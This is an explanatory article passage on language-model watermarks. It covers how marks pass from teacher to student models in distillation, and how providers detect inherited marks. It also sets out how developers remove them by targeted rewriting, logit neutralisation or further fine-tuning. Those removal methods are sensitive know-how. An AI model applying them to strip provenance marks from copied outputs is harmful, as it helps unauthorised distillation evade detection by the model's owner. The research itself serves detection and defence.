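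At two tokens, the student learned Gumbel-max far better than the green list, which is consistent with Gumbel-max producing more lopsided choices. But part of the gap may come from repetition, because the student also learned Gumbel-max's tendency to repeat text. About a third of the three-token sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 3 per cent before training.

The weak results could probably be improved. Gu and colleagues also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities after the watermark had altered them, which an outside company normally couldn't do. For the green list with a two-token window, training five times as long on more data lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. They saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

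An inherited mark also responds differently to sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model always outputs its most probable token, so a Gumbel-max sampler has no choice to influence and its watermark disappears. The student's inherited mark got stronger at zero, because the key had already influenced which token was most probable. For Gumbel-max with a two-token window, the median p-value fell from 10⁻¹⁵ at normal temperature to 2 × 10⁻²² at zero. A user who lowered the temperature to remove an inherited mark would therefore make it easier to detect.

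### Finding a faint trace

Gu and colleagues wanted the student to learn the watermark, and every passage in its training data carried one. A developer who buys some answers from a commercial model, or collects them from the web by accident, trains on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) asked how small the marked share could be before the provider could no longer detect it.

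The provider's ordinary detector doesn't work well on the student's answers. The student can only have learned the key's effect on token choice after windows that appeared in its marked training text. After all other windows, its choices are unrelated to the key, and those tokens make the evidence in the remaining few hard to detect.

If the provider has the student's weights, it can use a much more sensitive test, which Sander and colleagues call reading mode. The student doesn't write anything:

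1. The provider takes text that its own watermarked model wrote, ideally the text it suspects the developer of using.
2. It feeds this text through the student and records, at each position, the token to which the student gives the highest probability.
3. It uses the key and the preceding tokens of the text to rebuild the green list for that position, and checks whether the predicted token is on it.
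4. It counts the green predictions over hundreds of thousands of positions and computes a p-value.

Each position in the marked text recreates a context in which the key favoured certain tokens. If the student trained on similar text, it is most likely to have learned the preference in those contexts.

If the provider can't access the student's weights, it has to prompt the student and score its answers. Sander and colleagues improved this version of the test by scoring a token only when its window often occurs in the watermarked model's output. With 1 per cent marked data and 75,000 scored tokens, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

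### Why repeated phrases have to go

Both versions of the test fail badly if they count repeated phrases. Sander and colleagues give the example of a marked text that reads "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." When a model reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because it has just read the same sentence. If "nice" is on the green list for that window, the prediction counts as evidence of training on marked text, even if the model was never trained on any.

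The provider therefore ignores any window that has already appeared in the text the student is processing or in the prompt it is answering. It also counts each combination of window and predicted token only once across the whole test, as an ordinary detector does within a single text.

These rules help prevent false positives. Sander and colleagues ran the test on a model that had never trained on marked data, for which p-values should average 0.5. With the rules, they averaged 0.46 in reading mode and 0.42 through prompts. Without the second set of exclusions, for windows already in the text or prompt, the reading-mode average fell to 0.053, and the prompt-based test gave values below 10⁻³⁰. The prompt-based result would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the developer had trained on marked text, when the model had only repeated parts of the questions.

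### How little marked data is enough

For the main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all. The watermark used a green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary, a δ of 3 and a two-token window. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures in which 0 to 100 per cent of the examples were watermarked.

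The result depended on whether the provider had the student's weights or only access to its API, the interface through which customers send prompts and receive text. It also depended on whether the provider had kept the exact answers the developer bought or did not know which texts the developer used.

| | Provider kept the texts used in training | Provider doesn't have those texts |
|---|---|---|
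| **Student's weights available** | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data |
| **API only** | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ needs about 10% marked data |

A provider has the resources for even the hardest case, which took about 10,000 queries and 1.5 million generated tokens. Filtering left 600,000 of those tokens.

A provider's archive helps detect the mark even if most of its texts were not used in training. When 5 per cent of the training data was watermarked and only one in a thousand archived texts had been used in training, reading mode gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. When one in ten had been used, the p-value fell below 10⁻³⁰. Methods that look for memorised texts rather than a watermark stopped working once less than about 2 per cent of the archive had been used in training.

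The trace grew stronger the more closely the student fitted its training data. With fully marked data and 10,000 scored predictions, one pass through the data gave a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ and four passes gave 10⁻³⁵. With the usual three passes, a tenfold increase in the learning rate lowered the p-value from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Q-LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, left a weaker trace, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. Varying the teacher's size from 7 to 65 billion parameters made almost no difference. A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the trace but didn't remove it.

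The provider doesn't need to know the language of the marked data either, although a wrong guess makes the evidence much weaker. After training on marked English text, the student showed a very strong trace when continuing English Wikipedia articles. The trace was weaker in four other languages, with p-values from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², probably because those languages share few windows with English. The provider can test several languages and combine the results.

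These extreme p-values warrant some caution. Sander and colleagues trained one student per setting and calculated error bars by running the test on different chunks of text, so the error bars don't show how much the trace would vary between training runs. They also checked for false positives on only one innocent model, using several keys and settings.

Testing so many tokens also magnifies small flaws in the key. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* notes that ordinary language favours some phrases over others, so a particular key can produce p-values that are too low or too high even on unmarked text. Suppose a green list should cover 25 per cent of tokens, but a model not trained on watermarked text uses green tokens 25.2 per cent of the time. The excess would go unnoticed in a short essay, but over a million tokens it is 4.6 standard deviations. The researchers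 therefore tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the one that gave the most accurate p-values. A provider could also run the test on models it knows were not trained on its watermarked text before accusing anyone.

### Longer windows leave weaker traces

The length of the watermark window made the largest difference in Sander and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned students entirely on marked continuations of Wikipedia articles and scored 30,000 tokens of each student's own text, without using its weights. For the green list, the average log₁₀ of the p-value was −43.7 with a one-token window, −10.2 with two tokens and −1.4 with four. For Gumbel-max, the averages were −47.2, −18.4 and −2.8. The marks in the training text were about equally easy to detect at every window length.

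A log₁₀ of −1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, or 1.75 standard deviations, which isn't enough for an accusation. The result is that weak because the test was small. If the same weak lean continued over 300,000 distinct tokens instead of 30,000, it would reach about 5.5 standard deviations, or a p-value below one in ten million. A long window means that more text is needed to detect the inherited mark, but it doesn't necessarily hide it.

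This matters for commercial models, since SynthID-Text generally uses a four-token window. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the parameters of Claude's version, so outsiders can't work out how strongly Claude's mark would pass to a student model.

### A reasoning model and its student

In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues at Meta repeated the experiment in 2026 under conditions closer to current practice. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The teacher worked through 5,000 mathematics problems that the student couldn't already solve, once under each of three watermarks and once without a watermark as a control. All three watermarks used three-token windows. The researchers discarded solutions that were wrong, unfinished or repetitive, then fine-tuned a copy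 of the student on what remained of each set.

| Watermark on the teacher's text | Solutions used | Student's p-value | Student's score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 10⁻²⁵ | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 10⁻³⁶ | 79.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 75.2% |
| None | 2,400 | – | 75.5% |

All three watermarks passed to the student model, including the scheme behind the marks in Gemini and Claude. Before the training, the student scored 64.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

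The students also learned about as much mathematics from marked solutions as from unmarked ones. When every student got the same number of solutions, the SynthID-Text student and the control both scored 78.8 per cent, the Gumbel-max student 77.7 and the TextSeal student 81.0. The differences are small and don't consistently favour either kind of data, so a developer couldn't tell from test scores alone that the data was marked.

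The p-values don't rank the watermarks fairly. TextSeal's figure comes from a more sensitive, entropy-weighted detector. Gumbel-max had the least training data because its loops spoiled more of the teacher's solutions. When the researchers gave every student the same amount of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace. A comparison of scoring rules in the same paper gives TextSeal a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁶. The exact exponent doesn't mean much, since either value leaves no practical doubt that the mark was there.

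### A trace in the weights is not a mark anyone can see

The *TextSeal* test used reading mode under its most favourable conditions. The researchers had the student's weights and fed it the same solutions it had trained on. A provider could do this only if the student's developer published the weights and the provider had kept the answers it sold.

The SynthID-Text result shows how faint an inherited mark can be. A typical solution by the teacher, a few thousand tokens long, alone gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The student's trace reached a similar level, about 7.5 standard deviations, only after the researchers pooled between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions. Because the number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of tokens, the same bias in a single 400-token answer would amount to about 0.1 standard deviations, while a detector with a 1 per cent false positive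 rate needs 2.3.

On this estimate, the detector would need well over 100,000 tokens of the student's text to flag it. The true number is probably higher, because the windows the student learned in training won't keep recurring in its new answers. In the 2024 experiments, when 10 per cent of the training data was marked, 250,000 scored tokens gave a p-value of 10⁻¹² in reading mode but only 10⁻³ through an API.

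A student model's weights can therefore contain convincing evidence of its origins even when the teacher's detector finds no mark in any single answer. A school that can reliably detect the teacher model's essays may be unable to detect the student model's. An inherited mark can help a company investigate whether another developer copied its model, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether one piece of text came from an AI. Gu and colleagues' students with short windows were the exception, and they trained on about 160 million marked tokens.

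### Test questions, images and scores

A provider can also use inheritance deliberately, by marking data that it doesn't want anyone to train on, such as a benchmark, a public set of test questions that developers use to compare models. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model's score overstates its ability. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, had a language model reword the questions in three benchmarks, using a green-list sampler to pick the words. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting the benchmarks into a few of the 10,000 training steps.

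Four such steps raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, by 4.3 percentage points, and reading mode detected the leak with a p-value of 10⁻³. On a larger benchmark, a 5,000-question sample of MMLU, the score rose 5.1 points and the p-value was about 10⁻⁶. The evidence was weaker on the smallest benchmark, where a gain of 3.1 points came with a p-value of 0.06. After 16 steps, the p-values for all three were below 10⁻¹². The test suits this purpose well because the benchmark's owner has the exact text, and because the evidence gets stronger the more the leak inflates the score.

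Longer windows made detection easier here, the opposite of the 2024 result. With 16 contaminated steps on ARC-Easy, 53 per cent of the student's predictions were green, against an expected 50, whether the window was zero, one or two tokens long. The share stayed the same because a small benchmark doesn't repeat its short phrases often enough for the student to learn them better than long ones. Repeats aren't counted, so only 5,000 predictions could be scored with no window, compared with 47,000 with a two-token window, and the larger sample improved the p-value from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³⁹. A short window is therefore better for the key-holder when the student has trained on a lot of text with many repeated phrases, but a longer one can be better when the marked text is scarce and the key-holder has all of it.

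A student model doesn't always inherit a watermark from the images it trains on. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, found that existing watermarks for these models don't pass to a student trained on their images. Diffusion models usually train on a compressed version of each picture, and the compression can erase the mark. If the mark survives compression, adding noise and learning to remove it can still destroy it. Other image generators produce a picture one token at a time, as language models produce text, and the researchers designed a watermark for these that does carry over. To be inherited, a mark has to survive in the form of the data that the student learns to predict. Text watermarks do,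 because they consist of token choices and the student learns to predict tokens.

A teacher can even pass on a mark without supplying any text. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied student models that write their own answers and learn from a teacher's scores through GRPO. The teacher's scores secretly favoured harmless habits, such as one style of quotation mark or one of two standard ways to solve a problem. The teacher added 5 per cent of the scoring scale to good answers with the favoured habit and subtracted the same amount from those with the alternative.

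GRPO can turn this small bonus into a strong signal. Suppose a student writes four equally good answers worth 90 points out of 100, two with the preferred habit and two without. The teacher scores them 95, 95, 85 and 85. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong. When the answers differ widely in quality, the bonus has much less influence.

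In tests of one habit at a time, the training made the preferred habit between 6 and 65 percentage points more common among correct answers, depending on the student and the test. Li and colleagues' detector identified all eight marked students in the two settings where they calibrated it, and it flagged none of 40 unrelated models. The result shows that a student can pick up a teacher's hidden preferences through scores, without training on any of the teacher's text. Because this mark is a visible habit rather than a keyed pattern in the tokens, the result doesn't show that a watermark like Claude's would also be passed on through scores.

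### Training a model on its own marked text

By default, a student trained on watermarked text inherits the mark. A student that had learned to avoid its teacher's watermark would pick green tokens less often than chance, and its p-values would be close to 1 instead of close to 0. The text experiments showed no such reversal. In Gu and colleagues' tests, even the students that learned the least had median p-values below 0.5.

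This also applies when a provider trains a new model on text from its older ones, whether on purpose or because that text has spread across the web. Suppose the provider still uses the same green list, and the new model has fully learned to give "grey" a probability of 88 per cent instead of 50. The sampler's boost then raises it to 98 per cent, so the watermark becomes stronger. With Gumbel-max, the new model would favour the word that the sampler was already going to pick. Its text would carry as much evidence of the watermark as before, but its answers would vary less. If the provider has changed its key, what the new model learned from the old one does not help it follow or avoid the new one. These outcomes are derived from the formulas, not measured, but they suggest that training a model on its own marked text is unlikely to teach it to escape its watermark.

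## Can a student model keep the teacher's skills and lose the mark?

A developer who distils a commercial model without permission wants its abilities and has good reason to remove any evidence of where they came from. Experiments suggest that the developer can often keep the abilities while removing the mark from the text the student writes. Removing it from the student's weights is harder.

Companies that sell access to leading models say unauthorised distillation now happens on a very large scale. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar allegations that month, according to the national security publication Lawfare. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*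 (September 2026), Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It counted over 151 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba between May and July.

These figures come from the accuser, and not everyone accepts the accusation. Chen and Zhang reported one objection in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), an article for the state-run Global Times. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called the allegations against Alibaba an attempt to curb China's progress and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself and says that leading labs routinely distil their own models. The counts also don't show how much of China's AI industry relies on American models, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of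 Model Distillation* (2026).

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account metadata and tips from other companies, and its September list of defences doesn't mention watermarks. The Alibaba exchanges predate Claude's watermark. But account records only show who collected the text, not which model a developer trained on it, and they are less useful when the developer bought the text from someone else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. An inherited mark could solve both problems if it survived a developer's attempts to remove it.

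### Three kinds of removal

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic test of attempts to keep a teacher's skills and lose its watermark, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* They had GLM-4-9b-chat, an open 9-billion-parameter model, write 200,000 questions and answers, then trained two Llama models on them, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters. They did this with two watermarks, a green list and SynthID-Text, each with a window of zero, one and two tokens. With no window, the key favours the same tokens at every position.

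In plain rewriting, a paraphrasing model reworded the teacher's answers before the student trained on them. In targeted rewriting, the researchers also steered the paraphrasing model away from tokens that the key seemed to favour. Neutralisation made those tokens less likely each time the trained student picked a word, and left the training data unchanged. For targeted rewriting and neutralisation, the researchers estimated which tokens the key favoured from how the marked text had changed the student's predictions. They didn't need the key, the provider's detector or the name of the watermarking scheme.

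The table gives median p-values for text from the 7-billion-parameter student. The "unmarked" column is a comparison without a watermark.

| Watermark and window | Tokens tested | Unmarked | No removal | Plain rewriting | Targeted rewriting | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, none | 3,000 | 0.60 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Green list, 1 token | 30,000 | 0.36 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.01 |
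| Green list, 2 tokens | 1 million | 0.48 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, none | 3,000 | 1.00 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text, 1 token | 30,000 | 0.31 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| SynthID-Text, 2 tokens | 1 million | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the window was short, plain rewriting greatly weakened the green-list mark but did not remove it, and the p-values of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ would still count as strong evidence. Targeted rewriting brought every p-value back to the range of unmarked text. For SynthID-Text with a two-token window, the student's text showed no mark even after a million tokens, so there was nothing to remove.

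Pan and colleagues also describe neutralisation as thorough removal, but some of the green-list mark seems to have remained in their results. With no window, the p-value after neutralisation fell from 0.08 for 1,000 tokens to 0.03 for 2,000 and 0.01 for 3,000, as it would if the model kept a weak but constant preference for green tokens. At 3,000 tokens, neutralisation cut the signal from about 19 standard deviations to 2.3. If the remaining preference stayed constant, a provider that tested 30,000 tokens would measure about 7 standard deviations.

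A developer might correct more strongly, but too strong a correction would itself be detectable, and the developer would have trouble knowing when to stop. *MarkTune* (2025), a study of weight watermarks, points out that someone without the key can't directly verify whether a mark is gone.

### What removal costs the student

Pan and colleagues also measured how much of the teacher's ability each student kept. MT-Bench has open-ended questions, and another model grades the answers. ARC Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions. The figures below are averages over the six watermark settings, calculated from the published scores of the 7-billion-parameter student.

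| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | ARC Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 2.64 | 41.8% | 34.1% |
| After distillation, no removal | 4.10 | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| With plain rewriting | 3.16 | 42.6% | 40.1% |
| With targeted rewriting | 2.71 | 41.0% | 39.4% |
| With neutralisation | 4.02 | 45.2% | 43.4% |

Learning from the teacher raised the student's MT-Bench score by about 1.5 points. The student kept roughly a third of that gain with plain rewriting, a twentieth with targeted rewriting and 94 per cent with neutralisation. So the method that removed the mark most completely also removed most of the benefit of distillation, at least for open-ended writing.

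That trade-off may not hold today. The rewriting lost quality because the paraphrasing model, Dipper, which dates from 2023, wrote worse answers than the teacher. A developer with a better paraphrasing model would probably lose less. The experiment was also tiny by commercial standards. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba about 750 times as many exchanges as Pan and colleagues had training examples. With that much text, many longer windows would recur often enough for a student to learn them, and perhaps for a developer to estimate them.

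### Why the mark and the knowledge come apart

The tokens a watermark key favours depend only on the last few tokens, while a model's predictions of the next word can depend on much more of the text. For example, a passage from a recipe and a passage from a court report might both end in "the". Training on a good teacher's answers might make "oven" more likely in the recipe and "defendant" in the court report. A key with a one-token window favours the same tokens in both, because both end in "the".

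Pan and colleagues checked this on 1,000 passages ending in "the". The changes from learning the teacher's content varied widely between passages, while the changes from the watermark were very similar. Averaging over many passages therefore mostly cancels out the content and leaves the key's preferences, so a correction based on that average interferes little with what the student has learned. The key's preferences also have nothing to do with meaning, so removing them erases none of the student's knowledge.

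Longer windows recur less often in the training data, which makes the key's preferences harder for the student's developer to estimate and harder for the student to learn. When a window accounted for fewer than about one in 20,000 windows in the training data, the student's choices after it looked almost unmarked. With a three-token window, neither watermark was detectable in a million tokens of the student's text. Lengthening the window therefore gives a provider little protection. The preferences a student inherits most strongly are also the easiest for its developer to estimate.

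### Hidden in the text, present in the weights

Neutralisation doesn't change the student's weights. If the developer publishes them, anyone can run the student without the correction, and its text will carry the mark again. Pan and colleagues tested only the student's text.

The evidence so far suggests that training the student further on clean text leaves much of the mark in place. In Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a second fine-tuning on human-written text raised the detection test's log₁₀ p from −15 to −8. The signal fell from about 7.9 standard deviations to 5.6, and the provider could make up for that by scoring about twice as much text.

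Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *Watermark Basins*, using a new test that needs only the student's text. The test compares gradients instead of counting favoured tokens. A gradient describes how a model's weights would need to change to make a given text more likely. The provider computes the average gradient of the student's answers on a small, clean model. It then has the teacher answer similar questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, and computes a gradient for each key. After removing the directions that ordinary models have in common, the provider ranks the keys by how closely their gradients align with the student's. If the real key ranks first out of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

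The researchers trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the new test detected 79 per cent of students when the watermark had a one-token window and 45 per cent when it had a three-token window. The older test, which counts tokens, detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively.

Students based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model were then trained further on unmarked material. For a three-token window at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the gradient test caught at least 95 per cent of such students when they had no further training.

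| Further training | Change in GSM8K score (points) | Caught by gradient test | Caught by token count | Caught with access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, school mathematics | +0.5 | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| GRPO, logic puzzles | −0.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GRPO, following instructions | −0.3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, multilingual mathematics | +6.0 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, general reasoning | +2.4 | 1% | 3% | 95% |

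Reinforcement learning barely affected the mark, but it also barely affected the students' scores, so a longer run might do more. Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had only 7 to 15 students each. Supervised fine-tuning on clean text improved the students' mathematics and hid the mark almost completely from both tests that use only the student's answers, but the provider could still find the mark in the weights.

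Chang and colleagues report the same pattern when a developer rewrites the teacher's solutions before training. The mark becomes unreadable in the student's text but can still be detected from the student's weights. Pan and colleagues' results for rewriting therefore don't prove that their students were free of the mark.

But finding the mark in the weights required the same ideal conditions as in the *TextSeal* experiment, with access to both the weights and the exact solutions used in training. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, which would meet the first condition. A developer who keeps the weights private and continues training on clean data would be much harder to catch. The gradient test also did no better than chance when at most 10 per cent of the training solutions carried the mark, and it usually missed students trained on mathematics when the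 researchers tested them on code or casual conversation.

### Losing the mark without trying

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, people decided to remove the mark and built the tools to do it. The students didn't learn to avoid the mark, and neutralisation counteracted what they had learned.

A developer can also weaken a mark unintentionally. The fine-tuning that hid it in Chang and colleagues' tests was ordinary training on useful material, which a developer might do anyway to improve a model. The developer might also ask the teacher for answers at a low temperature, to get more predictable text. At a temperature of 0.5 and with a three-token window, the gradient test caught 51 per cent of students, compared with 99 per cent at the normal temperature, and the token count caught 2 per cent, compared with 9 per cent.

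Mixing text from several teachers also weakens each teacher's mark. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers with a green-list watermark and 100,000 with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the green list rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and for SynthID-Text from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Dilution explains most of this effect, though the researchers describe it as a collision between watermarks. Each mark was in half of the data, and the green-list signal fell by about half, from 10.9 standard deviations to 5.7. Two marks cancelled out completely only when the researchers gave two teachers exactly opposite green lists, which independent companies wouldn't do by chance.

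If dilution is the main cause, each teacher's signal shrinks in proportion to its share of the data, and the amount of text a provider needs to detect it grows with the square of the number of teachers. With ten teachers contributing equally, each provider would need about a hundred times as much text as with one. Pan and colleagues found that detection got harder as they added teachers, while the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same.

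### Marks designed to survive distillation

Researchers have begun to design marks with the student in mind. Antidistillation sampling, an earlier defence, chose the teacher's words so that a student would learn less from them. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted it so that the student learns the mark more strongly instead. A plain green list gives every green token the same boost. Their method uses a small stand-in for the unknown student and adjusts each token's logit in proportion to

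q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one,

where q is the probability that the stand-in gives the token and L is the total probability of all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while a green token with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. The method therefore spends its effort on words that the student is likely to use, and avoids promoting unsuitable ones.

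At the same level of teacher accuracy on school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. The mark also held up better than a plain green list when the training data included some unmarked answers. But the main experiments didn't include deliberate removal. The mark still depends on a two-token window, so averaging over passages might expose it too. Chang and colleagues add that defences that alter the teacher's answers tend to make those answers less useful to honest customers.

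A weight watermark is present in the teacher's probabilities as well as in its text. In *MarkTune*, a student trained on such a teacher's full probabilities kept most of the mark. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught 92 per cent of the student's texts, compared with 98 per cent of the teacher's. The student was the same size as the teacher, and the result for smaller students is unknown.

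*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that students inherit a mark. It sets four formal goals: the test should recognise marked students, it should not flag unmarked ones, and neither the student nor the teacher should lose much accuracy. The goals don't include resistance to deliberate removal.

The same difficulty arises outside text. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) describes marks for image classifiers and for embedding services, which turn an input into a list of numbers that represents its content. The removal methods in the study could not remove the classifiers' mark without reducing accuracy. The embedding mark was easier to evade, because a developer can rotate all the lists of numbers together. A rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the copied service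 stays just as useful.

A mark might last longer if it were part of how the student behaves. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's situation, then trained small models from three other families on those answers. The teacher asked such a question in 91 per cent of its answers. The students did so in 81, 74 and 41 per cent of theirs, compared with less than 2 per cent for students of an ordinary teacher. When only about a fifth of the training answers had the question, the students still asked one in 16 to 32 per cent of their answers. Twenty volunteers rated conversations with and without the habit about equally.

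This mark doesn't depend on exact wording, so it might survive a paraphrase that would erase a keyed pattern. But Yang and colleagues paraphrased only the users' questions and left rewriting the answers for later work. A developer who noticed the closing questions could delete them before training. Many assistants also ask follow-up questions anyway, so a provider would struggle to estimate how often the test would flag an innocent developer.

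## Does further training erase a mark stored in a model's weights?

Ordinary fine-tuning usually erases most of a watermark stored in a model's weights, even when nobody is trying to remove it. This is a problem mainly for developers who publish their weights. They have reason to put the watermark in the weights, where it is copied along with the model, because whoever downloads the model also chooses the sampler and can turn off a watermark applied during sampling.

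People often download open models to change them. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, cite almost 200,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face as evidence that users commonly share edited versions. They call a mark durable if a detector can still find it in the model's text after such edits.

### How developers put a mark into the weights

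The most widely used way to store a mark in a model's weights is to train the model to match the probabilities that a watermarking sampler would produce, so that it inherits the sampler's mark. Gu and colleagues did this with some of their student models. The original key still detects the mark in the trained model's text.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, avoid training altogether. They add a small random number to every weight in one layer of the model, drawn from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The list of these numbers, ξ, is the key. To test a text, the owner computes its gradient g for that layer's weights and then calculates

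ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

The score ψ is high when the key ξ and the gradient point in similar directions. If a text was written without any contact with the key, ψ follows the standard normal curve whatever the text's content, and exceeds 2.33 in about one such text in 100. The marked model's own text tends to score higher, because adding ξ to the weights made text whose gradient aligns with ξ more probable. The test requires running the text through the model, which takes far more computing than counting green tokens.

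Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, change only the last step before the softmax. They give each token in the vocabulary its own small random bonus or penalty, so the model slightly overuses some tokens and underuses others in all its text. This works like a green list with no window. The detector adds up the bonuses and penalties of the distinct tokens in a text. Other researchers call the scheme Unremovable because of a proof that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove it without ruining the model.

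Reinforcement learning can also create or strengthen a mark when the reward favours detectable text. Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, alternated between training a model and training its detector. They rewarded the model for text that the detector scored highly, and trained the detector to tell the model's text from human writing. They then set the detector to catch 99 per cent of the texts that a 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote to continue news articles. It wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of human texts, compared with 34.6 per cent when they trained only the detector.

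This detector has no key, so its error rate has to be measured, as with a style detector. Xu and colleagues also left open whether it would still work after the model's weights changed. Two later teams tried to include the method in their comparisons but gave up. Gloaguen and colleagues couldn't get good enough text from it, and Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, got either repetitive text or very low detection rates.

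### Compression, merging and fine-tuning

Gloaguen and colleagues put the other marks into Llama 2 7B, modified the model in ways users commonly do, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each modification. The table gives the share of texts each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
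| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Half-and-half merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It barely affects the marks because it is designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Bakshi and colleagues found the same with two 7-billion-parameter models.

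Merging combines the weights of two models, usually to get the skills of both. If half of the change to the weights survives, roughly half of the push on the logits should survive too. A boost of 2 would fall to 1, and the chance of picking a green word over an otherwise equally likely word would fall from 88 to 73 per cent. Unremovable got better results partly because its merging formula left the bonuses at 71 per cent of their size instead of 50. Merging with the unmarked original is also a harsh test, since users more often merge descendants of the same marked model.

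Fine-tuning did the most damage, with no visible loss of quality. Gloaguen and colleagues measured perplexity, a rough sign of fluency that is lower when text is more predictable to another language model. For the distilled green list, it fell from 6.6 to 5.5 over the 2,500 steps on web text. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, did less damage. After 2,500 steps of LoRA, the detector still caught 52 per cent of texts when the training data was web text and 99 per cent when it was mathematics.

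These tests all used news text, but the mark fades faster in text on the subject of the fine-tuning. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned marked copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics or German. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, detection fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent in the subject each copy was fine-tuned on, and to between 28 and 40 per cent in other subjects.

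### Why clean text removes a mark

Fine-tuning on unmarked text reverses the process by which a student model inherits a mark. Suppose a marked model gives "grey" a probability of 88 per cent in a context where ordinary writers use it half the time. Training lowers the word's logit, on average in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, which starts at 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38, until the model's probability returns to 50 per cent. This can happen even if the user only wants a model that writes better German and doesn't know there is a mark.

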